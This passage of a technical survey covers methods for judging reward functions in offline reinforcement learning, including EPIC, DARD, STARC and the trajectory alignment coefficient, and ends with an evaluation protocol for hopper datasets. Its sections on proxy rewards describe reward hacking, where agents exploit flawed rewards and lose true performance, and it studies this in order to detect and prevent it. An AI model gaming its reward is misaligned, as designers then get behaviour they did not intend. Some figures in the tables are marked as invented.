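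Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to test this weakness. In a task where a ball must travel round a wall to a goal, Mirage matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from a random policy and less than 0.0001 on expert data. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached more of the maze. Agents trained on Mirage got a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A flaw could go undetected in the same way on D4RL's *random* and *expert* datasets.

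The theory behind EPIC contains the same condition. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is a limit on how many times more often the best policies make any transition than the sample does. If a best policy needs a transition that is missing from the data, no finite K exists and the guarantee disappears. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by 1,600K.

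An EPIC distance computed on an offline dataset therefore measures how closely two rewards agree on recorded behaviour. This is useful for judging a training signal, since a pessimistic agent stays close to the data, but less useful for judging the benchmark's score, which depends on what the agent does in the simulator.

EPIC also evaluates transitions that could never happen, because it pairs states with next states at random. For example, the hopper's reward formula would give 125 points for a one-metre jump in a single step. Learned rewards are less predictable on such transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates these rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. Their distance, DARD, instead draws next states from the environment's dynamics. STARC can also use recorded transitions,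 with the behaviour policy's value function, but its guarantees do not cover states missing from the data.

Both methods can also miss problems caused by early termination. They treat tasks as if they never end, so adding a constant to every recorded reward doesn't change their results. On the hopper's recorded steps, a survival bonus of 1 and a survival penalty of 1 have an EPIC distance of 0, although the penalty can make it optimal to fall over. A researcher can correct this by adding a "fallen" state, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward, and including it in the sample.

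### Agreement with judgements of behaviour

EPIC and STARC need a trusted reward for comparison, and a benchmark usually has none. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use people's preferences instead. A person ranks a set of behaviours, the researcher ranks them again by return, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* measures how well the rankings agree. It is a Kendall rank correlation with an allowance for ties:

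(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

As an example, the table lists five invented hopper episodes in order of preference for a person who cares about distance. The hopper moves at a constant speed within each episode.

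| Episode | Steps | Distance | Return | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained run | 1,000 | 16 m | 3,000 | 300 |
| Run with a fall halfway | 500 | 8 m | 1,500 | 298 |
| Slow hop | 1,000 | 5 m | 1,625 | 163 |
| Short run with a fall | 200 | 3 m | 575 | 249 |
| Standing still | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 | 100 |

Five episodes make ten pairs. The undiscounted return orders eight pairs as the person did and reverses two, ranking the slow hop above the run that fell halfway and standing still above the short run. With no ties, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the person considered the last two episodes equally bad, it would be (8 − 1)/√(9 × 10), or 0.74. A person who strongly disliked falls might agree with the return on all ten pairs, giving a coefficient of 1.

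The discounted return reverses only one pair, the slow hop and the short run, so its coefficient is 0.8. The same reward can therefore match a person's ranking more closely when it is discounted for training than when it is summed without discounting for D4RL's score. Researchers should report the coefficient for both returns.

Ties can make a good measure look worse than it is. Suppose two of five ants reach the goal in AntMaze, and a person ranks the faster success first and the three failures by how close they came. The benchmark return ranks both successes above all three failures, as the person does, but it ties the two successes and ties the three failures. It therefore orders six of the ten pairs, all correctly, and Kendall's tau-b is 6/√(10 × 6), or 0.77.

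Muslimani and colleagues recommend calculating the coefficient from qualitatively different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a version of the Hungry Thirsty grid world, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Preference studies often use short segments cut from the middle of recorded episodes, which do not meet this condition.

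Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, so the study did not test how well the method works with inconsistent human judgements.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. One of the researchers had labelled the preferences by watching videos. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. The second figure has a standard error of 20 points across five people, which is possible only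 if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four nearly always failed. The study is encouraging, but the gap would have roughly halved if one more person in that group had found a reward that worked.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models, including one for the hopper, to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Researchers who do this need to test the model on separate comparisons, because the training comparisons are no longer an independent check.

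### Can these scores predict training success?

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested learned reward models on 250 recorded attempts by a physical robot arm at five tasks, including stacking cups. People gave each attempt partial credit from 0 to 1. The paper then scored the models in two ways. *Trajectory ranking* is the Kendall correlation between the human credit and the average predicted reward. *Success detection* is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher average predicted reward than a randomly chosen failure.

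The two measures can disagree. If covering 5 metres counted as success for the five hoppers above, every success would have a higher return than every failure, so success detection by return would be perfect even though the ranking score is only 0.6. Averaging the reward over an episode, as Thiruvenkadam and colleagues do, would also hide some falls, because the hopper that fell halfway earned 3 points per step, the same as the one that kept running.

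The researchers then used selected reward models to improve a robot policy on three tasks. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the policy's success rate correlated at 0.40 with trajectory ranking and 0.24 with success detection, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The tests did identify the one clearly broken reward, which gave about half credit for stacking cups before any cup had moved. Training on it cut the success rate from 45 to 5 per cent.

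Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a useful correlation. Training also included a human label for success, which may have compensated for weak reward models. For now, the evidence supports using such scores only to reject bad rewards.

### Testing a reward by optimising it

A reward can agree with the task on ordinary behaviour and fail only when a capable agent maximises it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of increasing capacity on faulty "proxy" rewards and scored them by the true reward. They built nine proxies in four environments, with three kinds of fault:

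- *Misweighting*: the proxy has the right ingredients but the wrong balance, as the hopper's reward would if it paid too much for survival.
- *Ontological*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Adroit's reward resembles this, since it counts how long the door stays open when the task is to open it.
- *Scope*: the proxy covers only part of what matters, like a kitchen reward that checks four objects and ignores the rest of the room.

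The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four, the behaviour changed abruptly as the agents became more capable, so a test with a small agent could have missed the problem.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that this policy visits, which is why a designer might trust it. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

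In offline learning, the behaviour policy is the natural reference policy, and pessimism keeps the agent close to it, which can hide a bad reward. In hopper-medium, longer episodes cover more ground, so survival looks like a good proxy for distance. This compares whole episodes, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues correlate rewards step by step. An unconstrained agent could maximise survival by standing still, but ATAC kept hopping even when trained on zero rewards, presumably because the data contained no lasting example of standing still. On hopper-random, where the data did allow standing still, ATAC trained on the reversed reward barely moved.

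Researchers can weaken the algorithm's pessimism in stages and track both the task metric and the return on the training reward. Tracking the return helps separate a misspecified reward from inflated value estimates, which weaker pessimism also allows and which can make an agent fail even if its reward is perfect. If the return and the task metric both fall, the algorithm has probably failed, but if the return rises while the metric falls, the reward is misspecified. Researchers can also train an agent online in the simulator with the same reward, which removes the limits of the dataset.

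Penalizing an agent for departing from a reference policy can also rule out the best policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a penalty strong enough to discourage hacking but weak enough to allow the best policy. In one of their four grid worlds, no such penalty existed for any of ten seeds.

### Artificial flaws in MuJoCo rewards

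Experiments on faulty rewards need a true reward for comparison, and researchers often use the standard MuJoCo reward. Skalse and colleagues labelled Reacher's usual reward "GroundTruth". Li, Hu and colleagues treated D4RL's locomotion rewards as correct and reversed some of their signs to make faulty ones.

Opryshko and colleagues follow the same approach with three precisely defined flaws. A half-cheetah that runs faster than 6 metres per second with its front tip low enough earns a bonus of at least 230 points per step. A four-legged ant that moves fast and hits the ground hard earns at least 4,000. In Reacher, the arm earns a one-time bonus of 50 points for staying in a small region for 15 steps. They measure true performance by the standard reward without the bonus.

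The method is meant to keep the agent from learning these tricks. When the agent observes a surprising reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new transition and one without. It discards the transition if the copy trained on it scores lower by the original agent's current estimates of reward and value. Over ten seeds per task, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the standard reward.

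Because the researchers know exactly where the flaw is, they can use this design to test whether a method detects or resists it, and how much the method impairs normal learning. But the design doesn't test whether the standard reward is right, so an ant that gallops and sometimes falls, or a half-cheetah that slides on its back, would count as a success if its standard return were high.

The artificial flaws are also unusually conspicuous. At the threshold, the half-cheetah's bonus is more than 30 times its speed reward, while the hopper's survival bonus is a modest constant present from the first recorded step. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not reject a flaw that the agent's reward model had already learned to reward. Detecting sudden, large bonuses is therefore weak evidence that a method could find a wrong weight in an ordinary benchmark reward.

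### A protocol for one dataset

These tests fit together into a procedure for comparing a new training reward with the benchmark's:

1. Choose a task metric before training, and report it alongside the benchmark score.
2. Score a varied set of policies by both, and compute the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.
3. Train control agents on a constant reward and on the reversed benchmark reward. Prepare the data identically for every reward, including any falls.
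4. Repeat with several algorithms, including behaviour cloning, and give every reward the same tuning budget.
5. Report the mean and spread of each training reward. Then shift and rescale the benchmark reward to match the new one, and train on it again.
6. Repeat everything on a dataset where the control agents do badly.

The table applies this to hopper-medium, with hopper-medium-replay as the second dataset. The new reward's results are invented for illustration, and the others are the earlier ATAC and behaviour cloning results from Li, Misra and colleagues.

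| Training reward | Medium, score | Medium, distance | Medium-replay, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 53.3 | 9.4 m | 26.7 |
| Benchmark | 84.8 | 15.4 m | 101.5 |
| Benchmark, falls deleted | 88.1 | 16.1 m | 99.4 |
| Zero, falls deleted | 94.0 | 16.3 m | 65.7 |
| Reversed, falls deleted | 91.5 | 15.7 m | 48.1 |
| New reward, falls deleted (invented) | 94.7 | 16.5 m | 80.0 |

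*Task metric and measure.* With distance as the metric, the benchmark score ranks nine of the ten pairs of real agents correctly, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.8. In the tenth pair, the agent trained on the reversed reward outscored the agent trained on the benchmark reward without falls but travelled 0.4 metres less. With average speed as the metric, the correlation would be negative, because the agents trained on wrong rewards were slower but fell less. All five agents hop, so the researcher should add policies that stand still or that run and fall, since return and distance disagreed in those cases in the invented episodes above.

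On hopper-medium, the new reward beats the benchmark reward by about 10 points, or by 7 with the falls deleted. But it beats the zero reward by only 0.7, so there is no good reason to attribute the gain to what the new reward contains. The dataset's high estimated positive bias and AWR's zero degradation point to the same problem. Researchers could also reverse the new reward as a control. If the score stayed near 94, the information in the labels would hardly matter.

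IQL's worst control agent scored only about 52 on this dataset, which leaves more room for a good reward to improve on it. But deleting the falls can itself hurt IQL's performance, so the fair comparison is with IQL trained on the benchmark reward after the same deletion.

*Shift and scale.* The benchmark reward averages about 3.1 points per recorded step in hopper-medium. Suppose the new reward has the same spread but averages 8. The researcher should add 4.9 to every benchmark reward and train again. If this agent also scored about 94, the shift alone would be enough to explain the gain, either by increasing the incentive to survive or by affecting the algorithm's pessimism.

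On a second dataset, hopper-medium-replay, the new reward beats the zero reward by 14 points but trails the benchmark reward by 19, with the falls deleted in each case. From these invented numbers, the researcher could conclude that the new reward contains useful information about the task but is a worse training signal than the benchmark reward, despite its 10-point lead on hopper-medium.
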